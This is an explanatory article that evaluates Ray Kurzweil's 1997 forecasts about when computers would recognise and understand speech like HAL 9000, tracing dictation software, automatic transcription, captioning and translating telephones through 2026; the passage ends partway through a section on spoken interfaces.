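# Kurzweil's 1997 forecast of when computers would understand speech like HAL 9000

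## What did Kurzweil predict in 1997, and on what grounds?

In 1997 the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast when computers would take dictation, transcribe a film, interpret telephone calls and hold a conversation. The forecast appeared in "When Will HAL Understand What We Are Saying?", his chapter in *HAL's Legacy*, an anthology in which computer scientists compare HAL 9000 with the machines of their own day. HAL is the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film by Stanley Kubrick and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. It understands everything the crew say, replies in fluent English, plays chess and reads lips. In Clarke's novel of the same name, HAL says it became operational on 12 January 1997. David Stork, chief scientist at the Ricoh California Research Center, created the anthology to mark that date.

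Some of those forecasts looked only a year or two ahead, so it matters that Kurzweil wrote in 1996. His forecasts for 1997 were about the next year's products. Stork's talk abstract *HAL's Legacy* (1997), which shares the book's title, gives the release date as October 1996, while Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind is Going* (1996) lists a January publication date and a web edition with some of the chapters in full. Either way, readers had the text before HAL's birthday. Kurzweil's chapter is the longest of the sixteen, at forty pages, according to the contents list of the paperback, Stork's *HAL's Legacy* (1998).

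Kurzweil also sold speech recognisers. He founded Kurzweil Applied Intelligence in 1982, and the firm released a 1,000-word recogniser in 1985 and a 20,000-word one in 1987, according to the Advanced Technology Program's *Developing Continuous Speech Recognition Technology that Uses Natural Language Processing Commands*, a US government case study of the company. He was still its chief technical officer when Garfinkel (1997) reported on the field for Wired magazine in *Happy Birthday, HAL*. So he had seen prototypes that outsiders had not, and he had a commercial reason to make the next generation sound close.

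### The terms of the problem

Speech recognition is turning speech into the right written words, while speech understanding is working out what the speaker means well enough to respond correctly. The question in the title of Kurzweil's chapter is about understanding, but most of the dates he predicted are for recognition.

Early dictation programs required discrete speech, with a short pause between words or brief phrases. Ordinary speech is continuous, and most of the gaps people think they hear between words do not exist. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1994) includes a sound trace of the phrase "grey whales", in which nothing separates the two words. A program that handles continuous speech therefore has to work out where each word begins and ends while also identifying the word. A larger vocabulary makes recognition harder because it contains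 more words that sound alike. The remaining difficulty is speaker independence, which means recognising voices the system has not trained on. Makhoul and Schwartz gave a rule of thumb that, with the same total amount of training speech, a speaker-independent system made about four times as many errors as one trained only on its user, and that it needed about fifteen times as much data to match that system's accuracy.

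Kurzweil listed three features of speech recognition, all of which HAL has: large vocabulary, speaker independence and continuous speech. A buyer could choose one of the three in 1991 and two in 1997.

*Look, no hands* (1996), Route Fifty's review of Kurzweil VOICE 2.0, gives some idea of what two out of three was like to use. The program, made by Kurzweil's own firm, sold for about $493 and offered vocabularies of 30,000 or 60,000 words. It worked for a new user straight away, then after about 800 words prompted the user to record 480 more, which was supposed to raise accuracy above 90 percent. But the user had to pause for about a sixth of a second between words and correct each mistake as it appeared. The reviewer liked the program for controlling menus but kept losing the thread when trying to dictate the review with it.

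The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate. Cole, Mariani and colleagues (1995), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Human Language Technology*, defined it as

$$E = 100 \times \frac{S + I + D}{N}$$

where S counts the words wrongly substituted, I the words inserted, D the words left out, and N the words in the test. Suppose someone says "let's talk about how to recognise speech", which is seven words, and the program prints "let's talk how to wreck a nice beach". It has dropped "about", put "wreck" for "recognise" and "beach" for "speech", and added "a" and "nice". That makes five errors in seven words, or 71 percent.

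### Five lessons about hearing

Kurzweil's own example is an old joke in the field, that "wreck a nice beach" sounds nearly the same as "recognise speech" when spoken quickly. A listener picks between them by knowing what the conversation is about. The example illustrates the first of five lessons behind his view of the problem, that a recogniser needs many layers of knowledge at once: which sounds a language uses, which sounds make up which words, which words tend to follow which, and ideally what the speaker is talking about. The programs of the time handled word order with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to come next. The usual kind used only the previous two words, and its makers trained it on millions of words of text. That was often enough to favour "recognise speech" in an article about computers, even though the model contained no knowledge of what a beach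 is.

His next lesson is that speech varies greatly. Cole and colleagues give the example of the letter t, which makes a different sound in "two", "true" and "butter", and of "gas shortage", which Americans pronounce as "gash shortage". Accents, colds, moods and microphones also change the signal. Because of this variation, a program cannot recognize words by matching them against one stored template per word.

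The raw sound wave is a poor guide to what someone said, so a recogniser first analyses it by frequency. It measures the sound's energy in each frequency band over a window of about 20 milliseconds, and repeats this a hundred times a second. The inner ear does something similar.

Kurzweil also held that a system should learn from the person speaking to it, as VOICE did from its enrolment session and from corrections. There was good evidence for this claim. Makhoul and Schwartz describe a pilot experiment with four non-native speakers of American English, whose error rate was eight times that of native speakers. Adjusting the system with two minutes of recorded speech from each speaker cut their error rate to about a fifth of what it had been.

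The last of the five lessons, computing power, is the only one that came with a growth rate Kurzweil could use to project dates. He relied on Moore's law, under which the speed and density of computer chips double about every 18 months. Continuous speech needs a much larger search than discrete speech, so faster chips would bring it within reach of a desktop machine. This reasoning was sound but incomplete. By Makhoul and Schwartz's account, workstations had become about a hundred times faster over the previous decade, while better search algorithms had contributed at least another factor of a hundred. Moore's law covers only the hardware gain. Nobody had a similar growth rate for algorithms, still less for the top layer of knowledge, which concerns what the speaker means.

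### The soundtrack test

To show how close computers already were to HAL's speech recognition, Kurzweil tested VOICE on the film's soundtrack. He chose a scene in which the astronaut Dave Bowman has seven lines and played four of them to the program, which recognised all four correctly. It also recognised five utterances of the name "HAL". Kurzweil concluded that, apart from the limit to discrete speech, HAL's speech recognition already existed.

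The test cannot support that conclusion. The program had trained beforehand on two of the four phrases, and the other two were both the word "Sure". Apart from the material it had trained on, the test covered only one common word, spoken twice, and a name. It left out three of the seven lines. A film actor's short replies also have silence before and after them, which the program needed.

Much larger tests from the same period gave different results. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the best published machine scores with those of human listeners on the same or similar material. When people read business news aloud into a good microphone close to the mouth, the best system had an error rate of 6.6 percent. The rate rose to about 24 percent with a cheap microphone that picked up sound from all directions. A panel of human listeners stayed below 1 percent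 with either microphone. On spontaneous telephone conversations, a leading system got 43 percent of words wrong, compared with 4 percent for human transcribers.

These systems recognized continuous speech, so Kurzweil's exception covers part of the gap, but it doesn't cover the microphone result, because only the microphone changed. HAL listens through microphones all over a ship to people who have not rehearsed. Recognition in 1996 worked for short, separated phrases from a cooperative speaker, and matching HAL would have required much more than removing the need for pauses.

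### The forecasts

| What Kurzweil forecast | Date he gave |
|---|---|
| Dictation programs for a restricted domain such as medicine or law | 1997 or 1998 |
| Dictation of business English with a large vocabulary, speaker independence and continuous speech | Perhaps early 1998 |
| Control of PC programs by natural speech | Soon after that |
| A transcript of *2001* made from its soundtrack, with far more errors than HAL would make | By 2001 |
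| Unrestricted dictation as "the standard" | Around 2000 |
| Listening machines, which show deaf people a live written transcript of speech | No separate date |
| Translating telephones, which hear one language and speak another during a call | Demonstrated by the end of the century, common in the decade after |
| Routine conversation with computers embedded in everyday surroundings | No separate date |
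| Hardware equal to the human brain in computing power | Around 2020 |
| A map of the brain's circuitry | By 2050 |

Kurzweil's nearest-term predictions were supported by working technology. Hubbard (1997), in *Review of HAL's Legacy*, repeats his figure that about one in ten American emergency-room doctors already dictated reports to a speech recogniser in 1996. His forecast for medicine and law is therefore new only if it refers to continuous speech. Kurzweil's firm also had a laboratory system for controlling PC programs, which accepted about a thousand different Microsoft Word commands spoken without pauses. The Advanced Technology Program paid $1.7 million of the $2.4 million that this work cost between 1994 and 1997, because it believed private investors would find it too risky.

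Hubbard gives the accuracy in the business-English forecast as around 97 percent from the start, with no training by the user. That is an error rate of about 3 percent, or nine errors in a 300-word letter. The best laboratory system of 1994 made 7.2 percent errors on business news read aloud, and Cole and colleagues estimated that error rates were halving every two years. At that pace, the rate would fall to about 2.5 percent by late 1997. The forecast date of early 1998 therefore roughly fit the trend, provided that a product on an office PC could match a research system and that customers would speak as carefully as people reading the news aloud.

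Other experts expected slower progress. Victor Zue, Ron Cole and Wayne Ward, who wrote the same survey's section on recognition, expected continuous dictation with an unlimited vocabulary and no training to take "many years". Kurzweil predicted it would be standard about five years after they wrote. He seems to have been more cautious when talking to the press. Garfinkel reported that Kurzweil and Janet Baker, the president of the rival firm Dragon Systems, thought commercially viable continuous recognition was another two or three years off, which points to 1999 or 2000 rather than early 1998. Neither company would demonstrate its continuous system to a reporter.

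The forecast about the film's soundtrack is the safest in the table because it allows the transcript to contain far more errors than HAL would make, without specifying how many, so almost any transcript would satisfy it.

### No date for HAL

The table does not answer the question in the chapter's title, and Kurzweil never gave a year in which a computer would understand speech as HAL does. He ruled out 1997 and 2001, and allowed that "never" might be a reasonable answer if it meant the next couple of decades. He did give dates for brain-equivalent hardware and for a map of the brain's circuits, both steps toward building such a computer by copying the brain. A reader can take these dates as rough bounds, but he did not use them to set a date for HAL.

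Reviewers filled the gap in different ways. Kirkus Reviews (1996) said Kurzweil argued that by 2001 people would speak to computers and expect them to do as told. It contrasted him with two other contributors, Joseph Olive of Bell Labs and the AI researcher Roger Schank, who, it said, considered it nearly hopeless to get a machine to understand language. That account makes Kurzweil sound bolder about understanding than he was. It may also be unfair to Schank, who, in Hubbard's reading, thought that programs with a narrow speciality could already hold conversations like HAL's. Pham's February 1997 newspaper review, *Dave, Stop, I'm Afraid*, used the estimate of two decades for the hardware and concluded that HAL would remain a holy grail for the foreseeable future.

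Hubbard, a Stanford linguist who worked on computers in language teaching, was the most careful of them. He called Kurzweil's chapter the richest in the book and gave most weight to its short-term predictions because they extrapolated from existing prototypes. His summary allows ten years for unrestricted dictation, though Kurzweil expected it to be standard around 2000. For HAL's intelligence as a whole, Hubbard cited another contributor, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence and an adviser on the film, who estimated that it was 4 to 400 years away. Garfinkel himself guessed that machine understanding was 10 to 30 years away.

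Kurzweil often predicted both that a technology would work and that people would commonly use it. These claims should be scored separately, because a program may work years before many people use it, and "the standard" refers to use. Kurzweil made this distinction himself for translating telephones, giving one date for a demonstration and a later one for common use, and it is fair to apply it to every entry. An entry without a date can be scored only if he gave a year elsewhere, as he did for several of these predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which set them in 2009.

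## Did dictation and automatic transcription arrive when he said?

Continuous dictation software went on sale slightly before Kurzweil's forecast date of perhaps early 1998. Dragon Systems released NaturallySpeaking, a PC program for dictating general English, in June 1997, and IBM followed with ViaVoice in August. The date in the chapter proved more accurate than the more cautious one Kurzweil had given Wired.

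His dates for medicine and law were also correct. Peter Fleming and Robert Andersen, two speech-recognition consultants, reviewed the new programs in Speech Technology's *The Verdict is in for Continuous Speech*. By then Philips was selling a continuous dictation engine with medical and legal vocabularies, and IBM had a version for X-ray reports.

### What the first buyers got

The forecast for business English came with more conditions. As Hubbard read it, one was that the program should need no training, and neither product met that condition. Fleming and Andersen spent about an hour setting up each program and another hour reading aloud so that it could adjust to their voices. They warned that a newcomer could not start using either program right away. They were still delighted, and used the two programs to dictate their review.

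Vocabulary was no longer much of an obstacle. The Boston Globe's *Technically speaking* (1997) reported that NaturallySpeaking's dictionary had 230,000 words, against 30,000 or 60,000 in versions of Dragon's older discrete-speech program, and its reviewer rarely had to spell one out. Price was not an obstacle for long either. NaturallySpeaking listed at about $700 and sold for about $300. IBM then launched ViaVoice at $99 with a headset, and Dragon cut its basic edition to $349. The computer was often the larger expense, since NaturallySpeaking needed at least a 133 MHz Pentium with 32 megabytes of memory. That requirement fits Kurzweil's argument that dictation depended on faster chips, and Kurzweil (1999) credited Moore's law with making PCs fast enough.

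Accuracy is harder to establish because the figures depend so much on who was speaking and how. *Let's Talk!*, a Business Week cover story by Gross, Judge and colleagues (1998), reported that IBM's researchers had programs that recognised more than 95 percent of words, but dictation programs came close to that only in ideal conditions. Live Science's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works* (2007) put the first NaturallySpeaking at about 75 percent after 45 minutes of training, but that is a recollection ten years on and is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm of reviewers at the time.

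A more controlled test gave a result in between. Ridley's *Speech recognition turns in 90% accuracy rate* reports that researchers had six people train IBM's radiology program and then dictate the same twelve reports to it. The program got 90 percent right, below the 97 percent Kurzweil had forecast for business English, even though the speakers had trained it and it had to handle only radiology reports.

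The gap closed over the next decade. NaturallySpeaking averaged 91 percent accuracy in the test for Route Fifty's *Speech translations ring true* (2000), which the reviewer considered too low for everyday use. Version 7, released in 2003, made one or two errors in every 50 words in the test for eWeek's *Tool Helps Users Speak Up*. That is 96 to 98 percent accuracy, a range that includes Kurzweil's 97 percent. However, the testers had practised speaking clearly and had turned the accuracy settings up to maximum.

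Voice training remained important for longer than Kurzweil expected. Route Fifty's *Speech systems reduce the need for keyboards* (2001) described the dictation programs as speaker-independent and fairly good out of the box, but Nextgov's *Voice recognition* (2002) named training as the key to good performance. These descriptions can both be true if a program works tolerably for a new user and much better after training. By 2007, according to Live Science, a user could expect about 95 percent accuracy without training. Large-vocabulary continuous dictation therefore came on time, but it took about ten years longer to combine it with high accuracy for any speaker from the start, as he had described.

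### Kurzweil's company and voice commands

Kurzweil sold his own firm, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, in 1997 to Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech-technology company that wanted it partly to speed up work on continuous dictation, according to Speech Technology's *Dictation Products Break Through With More on the Horizon*. The resulting product, Voice Xpress, came out after its two rivals. Lernout & Hauspie claimed about 90 percent accuracy for some people without any training. The reviewer in Speech Technology's *Bold Beginning for A New Speech Recognition System* objected that a program that needs one word in ten corrected is not much use in daily work, and found that Voice Xpress was buggy and crashed occasionally. Kurzweil was happier with it, and dictated part of his 1999 book to Voice Xpress Plus at around a hundred words a minute.

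The two old rivals ended up in the same company. Lernout & Hauspie bought Dragon in 2000 and went bankrupt that year amid an accounting fraud. ScanSoft, which descended from Kurzweil's first major business, then acquired the speech technology and later renamed itself Nuance.

Kurzweil expected people to control PC programs by natural speech soon after dictation arrived, and this also came roughly on time. His firm had released a continuous command system by the time Fleming and Andersen wrote, and ViaVoice Gold could open Windows programs on a spoken command. In 1999 a reviewer for the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) described editing with ordinary sentences such as "Move this word back two words" instead of a string of separate commands. It is less clear whether people wanted this. Fleming and Andersen liked almost everything about the new programs, but still thought it was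 usually safer and more efficient to give commands by mouse or keyboard unless the user had a physical disability.

### Dictation as "the standard"

Kurzweil was wrong to expect that unrestricted dictation would be "the standard" around 2000. The software was improving. The reviewer for the Los Angeles Times (1998) had found a fair number of mistakes in the first NaturallySpeaking but thought version 3 was "finally ready for prime time". Sales remained small. Speech software for call centres and other telephone uses brought in $245 million in 1997, Gross and colleagues reported, and dictation programs brought in less. In 2003 eWeek still recommended NaturallySpeaking only to people who needed or strongly wanted an alternative to the keyboard.

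By then Kurzweil had moved the date. In the 1999 book he predicted that by 2009 people would create most of their text by continuous dictation. He also strengthened his claim about accuracy, predicting that the software would make far fewer errors than human transcriptionists.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, all from his 1999 book. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He combined the first two groups to claim a record of 127 out of 147, or 86 percent.

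Dictation appears in that list twice, with different grades. The prediction under computers that most text would come from dictation is graded "partially correct", while the one under education that most text would come from speaking is graded "wrong". The first entry also includes the claim about beating human transcriptionists, which should make it harder to satisfy, but Kurzweil did not address that claim when he discussed the entry. He wrote mainly about Dragon Dictation, an iPhone app that had become popular in December 2009. He also conceded that most text was not dictated, so both entries should be graded "wrong".

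Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, independently checked the forecasts in 2012. He divided the book's chapter on 2009 into 63 paragraphs, drew ten at random and gave each prediction until the end of 2011 to come true. He marked the dictation paragraph, one of the ten, false. He had no survey of how many people used dictation, so he relied on the prevalence of keyboards and the fact that he had never seen anyone dictate a long document. For accuracy, he relied on an assessment by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found software far less accurate than human transcription. Of the ten predictions, he judged five at least weakly true, four at least weakly false and one impossible to classify. He considered that a very good record for a decade-long forecast, but it made a true success rate of 86 percent very unlikely, and he concluded that Kurzweil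 was far too confident about his own accuracy.

Ten is a small sample, and the total number of predictions depends on how the text is divided. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* quotes an earlier self-assessment in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same book and counted 102 of them, or 94 percent, as entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong split the book's predictions into 172 statements for a larger follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil*, and had nine volunteers judge them. An overall percentage is little help in judging the dictation claim, both halves of which can be checked directly.

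Evidence from medicine, where dictation software has been used longest, contradicts the claim about human transcriptionists. In *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care*, the highest average accuracy in any study was 98.5 percent for software and 99.6 percent for people. That means almost four times as many errors for the software, though the comparison is loose because the figures come from different studies. A 2018 study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 clinical notes from two American health care organisations through each stage of editing. The software's draft had an error rate of 7.4 percent, and a professional transcriptionist reduced it to 0.4 percent.

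When Kurzweil marked his education prediction wrong, he added that speaking might plausibly overtake typing within ten years, by 2020. This was his third date for much the same prediction, and people still typed most of what they wrote that year.

### A transcript of the film

Kurzweil's forecast for 2001 was modest, since he expected only an error-ridden transcript of a film. In NIST's regular evaluations of leading laboratory systems, the best got about one word in seven wrong on broadcast news in the late 1990s. By 2000 they got about one in five wrong on telephone conversations between strangers, down from the 43 percent that Lippmann had reported three years before. The error rate on a film would probably have been higher, because a soundtrack adds music, sound effects and actors who whisper or shout, but such a system could still have produced the kind of transcript he forecast.

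Progress then slowed, and in May 2010 Robert Fortner declared the field dead in "Rest in Peas: the Unrecognized Death of Speech Recognition", a copy of which circulates as *Mispredicted Words, Mispredicted Futures* (2023). He argued that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001, when computers still made ten times as many errors as people, and that funding had dried up. He thought accuracy had stalled because computers didn't understand what words meant. If so, computers would have to become more intelligent before they could recognize speech well, whereas the expectation had been that speech recognition would lead quickly to intelligent computers.

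*Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, the industry's reply in Speech Technology, called Fortner's essay poorly informed. It compared declaring speech recognition dead because it falls short of HAL to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners cannot fly to the moon. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't refute Fortner's claim about accuracy, and the gap he described was real. His timeline fits conversation better than dictation, though. Commercial products kept improving after 2001 for a single cooperative speaker with a headset, while progress had stalled on transcribing people talking to each other.

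Progress resumed soon after he wrote, once researchers turned to deep neural networks. *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer 2021), a history from the Computer History Museum, reports that these systems had reached human-level performance by 2017, with an error rate of about 5 percent. Such claims rest on tests like Microsoft's in 2016, which gave professional transcribers and the company's own system the same recorded telephone calls. Both got about 5.9 percent of words wrong on conversations between strangers about a set topic, and about 11 percent wrong on calls between friends and relatives. IBM repeated the exercise in 2017 with transcribers who checked their work more thoroughly. Its system got 5.5 percent of words wrong on the strangers' calls, compared with 5.1 percent for the transcribers. The gap was much wider on calls between friends and relatives, at 10.3 percent for the system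 and 6.8 percent for the transcribers. Whether the machines had matched humans therefore depended on how carefully the transcribers worked and how casually the callers talked.

Accuracy still depends heavily on the type of speech. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, the leading models of 2025 got fewer than 2 percent of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks and around 10 percent wrong on recorded meetings, where people interrupt one another and sit at varying distances from the microphone. Spicer also listed accents and true speaker independence across a wide range of voices among the problems recognisers still had in 2021.

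A film is harder to transcribe than an audiobook but easier than a meeting. *2001* is an easy case because its dialogue is sparse and the actors rarely talk over each other. A transcript good enough to read without the film playing probably became possible in the second half of the 2010s, about fifteen years after a bad one did.

### Listening machines

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 deaf people would "commonly" carry listening machines that transcribed speech. Users could read the text or watch an animated figure sign it. He expected this to eliminate the main communication handicap of deafness.

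Kurzweil graded this prediction "partially correct". He argued that the technology existed, because NaturallySpeaking could handle continuous speech from any speaker and someone could build a listening machine with it. But Nuance had not pursued that market, so deaf people did not yet commonly use such machines, and nobody had combined speech recognition with the animated signing.

Even the partial credit is generous. Dictation software in 2009 served one person who wore a headset and adapted their speech to the machine, but a deaf person's device has to follow everybody else, including strangers across a table who have never trained it. Recognisers did worst in those conditions. In 1998 Raj Reddy, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gross and colleagues that a lively group discussion raised a dictation program's error rate from 10 percent to 50. Lippmann's results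 had shown how much a cheap, distant microphone alone could reduce accuracy. So a company's choice of market was probably not the only obstacle in 2009.

YouTube did introduce automatic captions for recorded video in November 2009, but they were bad enough that deaf viewers nicknamed them "craptions". The portable device Kurzweil described came about ten years later, as software on an ordinary phone. In 2019, Google released Live Transcribe, a free Android app that shows nearby speech as text. Google had worked on it with Gallaudet University, which teaches deaf and hard-of-hearing students. Apple added live captions to the iPhone in 2022, for both calls and speech in the room.

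These tools do what the listening machine was meant to do, but an error is a bigger problem for a deaf reader than for someone dictating a letter. The person dictating knows what they said and can fix the wrong word, while the deaf reader has only the transcript and can't tell from it when a plausible word is wrong. In transcripts of recorded meetings, about one word in ten is wrong.

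## Did translating telephones and talking to computers become common when he said?

Kurzweil expected researchers to demonstrate translating telephones by the end of the century and the phones to become common in the decade after. Researchers did demonstrate them, in some cases before he wrote, but the phones were not common by 2010. Translated calls reached mainstream phones only in the mid-2020s.

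### How errors pass down the chain

The chapter describes a chain of three programs. A recogniser turns the caller's speech into text, a translator puts the text into the other language, and a synthesiser reads the result aloud. The translator and synthesiser each work only from the output of the program before them. If the recogniser mistakenly outputs "wreck a nice beach", the translator may produce a well-formed sentence about a beach, and the synthesiser will read it clearly.

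An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how the losses add up. Suppose the recogniser gets 90 percent of sentences right, the translator correctly renders 90 percent of those, and the synthesiser makes 95 percent of the results intelligible. The share of sentences that survive all three stages is

$$0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.77$$

A question and its answer would both get through only about 59 percent of the time, assuming that they fail independently.

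*Spoken Dialogue Translation Systems Evaluation* (Blanchon, Boitet and Besacier, 2004) describes a test of how much speech recognition errors worsened a Japanese-to-English system's translations. Researchers compared the system's translations with those of Japanese people who had taken the TOEIC, a test of English for non-native speakers. The system performed like a person who scored 708 when it worked from correct transcripts, but like one who scored 548 when it worked from the speech recogniser's output.

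Multiplying the success rates of speech recognition and translation can overstate the effect of recognition errors, because some misheard words don't matter to the translation. In Nespole!, a later project on tourism, one test had the software restate French speech in French. It did so acceptably for 54 percent of segments when given perfect transcripts, and the recogniser preserved the meaning of 65 percent. Multiplying those figures predicts 35 percent for the two steps combined, but the measured result was 41 percent.

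Some newer systems replace the chain with one model that takes in speech and generates speech. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes one, released in June 2026, that keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, most of which a written transcript discards. Such a model can still misrecognize a word, but it doesn't have to translate from a single, possibly wrong transcript.

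### The demonstrations of the 1990s

The Japanese company NEC showed a small speech translation system in Geneva in 1983. On 28 January 1993, laboratories in Japan, the United States and Germany linked their systems to translate a conversation in front of reporters and television crews. Kurzweil's first prediction was therefore already true when he made it, unless he meant something better than the 1993 system.

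Morimoto and Kurematsu (1993), in *Automatic Speech Translation at ATR*, describe the Japanese part of the system, which their research institute near Kyoto built. Speakers had to talk phrase by phrase, and the conversations were enquiries about an international conference. With a vocabulary of about 700 words, the system correctly recognised and translated more than 90 percent of utterances, in about 25 seconds. When the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 1,500 words, accuracy fell to 63 percent and processing time doubled. They blamed the drop mainly on ambiguity in translation, so better speech recognition alone would not have fixed it.

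The same international group, C-STAR, tried again on 22 July 1999. The Japan Times' *Computerized speech interpretation takes new strides* (1999) noted that the earlier system had recognised only careful, grammatical speech, while the new one could handle speech at ordinary speed. According to Yokoo, Takezawa and Yamamoto, in *C-STAR International Joint Experiment toward Interpreting Telecommunications*, the new system had a vocabulary of about 13,000 words, tolerated hesitations and ran in nearly real time on a personal computer. The experiment connected speakers of Japanese, English, German and Korean. In the main test of spontaneous speech, a Japanese baseball fan tried to book a New York hotel room for the World Series. The recogniser made some mistakes, but the speakers got past them by repeating themselves and asking for confirmation.

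Germany's Verbmobil project aimed at mobile-phone users who spoke German, English or Japanese and wanted to arrange appointments, plan travel or get help with a PC. *Verbmobil*, by the project's director, Wahlster, reports that more than 80 percent of translations were "approximately correct" and that 90 percent of dialogue tasks succeeded.

Verbmobil ran several translation engines on each utterance, then chose one of the translations. Blanchon and colleagues report that in a test of more than 9,000 utterances in 2000, the software's choice was approximately correct 57 percent of the time from German to English and 53 percent from English to German. The scores rose to 88 and 86 percent when a person chose the best available translation, but a caller would not have that help. The success rate for whole tasks is more encouraging, since people could try again after a bad translation. It came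 from a test of 45 dialogues about appointments, with a supervisor on hand to solve technical problems.

Kurzweil demonstrated the same chain of three programs himself soon afterwards. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters with the head of MIT's computer science laboratory, he described using it to hold conversations with someone who spoke only German.

His first date was therefore correct, but the best-documented systems worked only within a restricted domain. Building a telephone that could translate conversations on any subject was harder.

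### Were they common by 2010?

Other forecasts at the time gave later dates. Language International's *ATR demonstration* (1993) reported that a practical system might not be in operation until 2008. In 1999 Yokoo and colleagues cited surveys that put practical use between 2010 and 2020. Kurzweil expected translating telephones to be common by about the start of that period.

Kurzweil made the claim more demanding in his 1999 book, where he predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use translating telephones "for many language pairs" and that personal computers would routinely be able to do the same. In his 2010 review, he conceded that no translating telephone was on sale as of June 2009, but he still graded the prediction "essentially correct", mainly because several phone apps came out later that year.

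His main example was Jibbigo, an iPhone app from a company founded by Alex Waibel, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. When it went on sale in October 2009, it translated only between Spanish and English. Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic versions followed in 2010. The app translated for two people sharing a phone, whereas Kurzweil had described a call. As evidence of its popularity, he noted that Jibbigo became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch in Tokyo. That ranking reflects a burst of downloads and is weak evidence of how many people regularly spoke through the app.

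Elsewhere in the review he graded a very similar prediction simply "correct", again citing Jibbigo. That prediction was that hearing people would commonly use listening machines that translate speech in real time.

In IEEE Spectrum, John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, objected to this way of scoring. He argued that Kurzweil rejected literal readings of his predictions as "myopic" but defended the predictions through their precise wording and unusual meanings of everyday words. One of Rennie's examples was a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie pointed out that if smartphones were enough to make that true, it was already true when Kurzweil gave the talk.

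Kurzweil answered critics of his predictions for 2009 by arguing that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous. He also accused critics of selection bias, citing a commentator who listed three of his successes and five supposed failures out of 147 predictions. Because he had made his predictions by decade, he argued, one that came true a year or two late still supported his view of the future.

The complaint about selection is fair when a critic estimates Kurzweil's overall accuracy from a few misses, but it doesn't affect whether this prediction came true. A product that was not on sale until the second half of 2009, and then worked for only one language pair, was not common in any ordinary sense, even though he is right that something can be common without being everywhere.

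Kurzweil's defence about lateness conflicts with his reason for making forecasts. He says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie made the same point about businesses, saying that anyone who had brought out a product in the 1990s that depended on widespread speech translation could have been in trouble. By the chapter's wording, the demonstration came on time but the technology was not in common use by then, even if the decade is counted as running to the end of 2010.

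### When ordinary phones began to translate calls

The Japanese phone company NTT Docomo launched a service that translated live calls in November 2012. Two years later, Skype began testing spoken translation between English and Spanish in its internet calls. Translated calls only began to become an ordinary feature of phones worldwide in January 2024, when Samsung introduced built-in call translation, in 13 languages, on its Galaxy S24 phones.

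In September 2025, Apple added spoken translation to iPhone calls and, through its AirPods earbuds, to face-to-face conversations. The earbud version started with five languages and required an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to AppleInsider's *Live Translation will also work with AirPods 4 and AirPods Pro 2*. In December, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced a test version of live speech translation through headphones.

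In June 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which brought the feature to Android and iPhone users worldwide in more than 70 languages. Google says it speaks continuously, a few seconds behind the speaker, while older systems wait for each person to finish. The company also began adding it to Google Meet, its video-calling service, which had offered only five languages, always to or from English. The new version allows more than 2,000 language combinations in a meeting, but in June only selected business customers could try it.

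Google supports its claims about quality mainly with praise from partner companies, and independent reviewers of translation earbuds have been more reserved. Egbon (2026), in *How do translation earbuds actually work?*, warned buyers to expect lower accuracy in real use than makers advertise, and called the technology "far from mature". Cervantes (2026), in *The Timekettle LiveTalk earbuds can play audio, translate, and help you learn*, used a pair that handles 54 languages for a couple of weeks. He said only that "we seem to be closer" to the fall of the language barrier.

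The number of people who use spoken translation is harder to establish. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) gives a figure of 1 billion users, but that covers the whole service. *Google Translate turns 20* (PPC Land, 2026) reports about a trillion translated words a month, a total that includes Google Search and the company's tools for translating images and text on a screen. *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android* (Kapur, 2026) has a figure for live translation specifically, reporting that more than a third of sessions last longer than five minutes. This suggests that many people use the feature for more than a quick phrase, but without the total number of sessions it doesn't show how common such use is. Kapur's examples are airport announcements and guided tours, not telephone calls.

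Translating telephones were widely available by 2025 or 2026, about 15 years after Kurzweil expected them to be common. It is still unknown whether people commonly make translated calls.

### Talking to computers

Kurzweil also expected people to converse routinely with computers in their surroundings, but he gave a date for this only after the 1997 chapter. In his 1999 book, he predicted that spoken interfaces would be everywhere by 2009 and that most routine purchases and reservations would take place between a person and a "virtual personality". In the 2005 talk that Rennie criticised, Kurzweil said that by 2010 computers would be embedded in clothing and the environment, and people would be interacting with virtual personalities.

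People were already talking to computers in a very limited way when he wrote the chapter. In 1992 the American phone company AT&T introduced a system that let callers choose a type of operator-assisted call by saying one of five phrases, such as "collect" or "calling card". Speech menus, which accepted only a short list of answers and so fell short of conversation, spread through banks and travel companies over the next decade. In 2001 Amtrak, the American passenger railway, introduced an automated agent called Julie, which asked callers one question at a time to give them train information. Many people used such systems, often because companies made them do so before they could speak to an employee.

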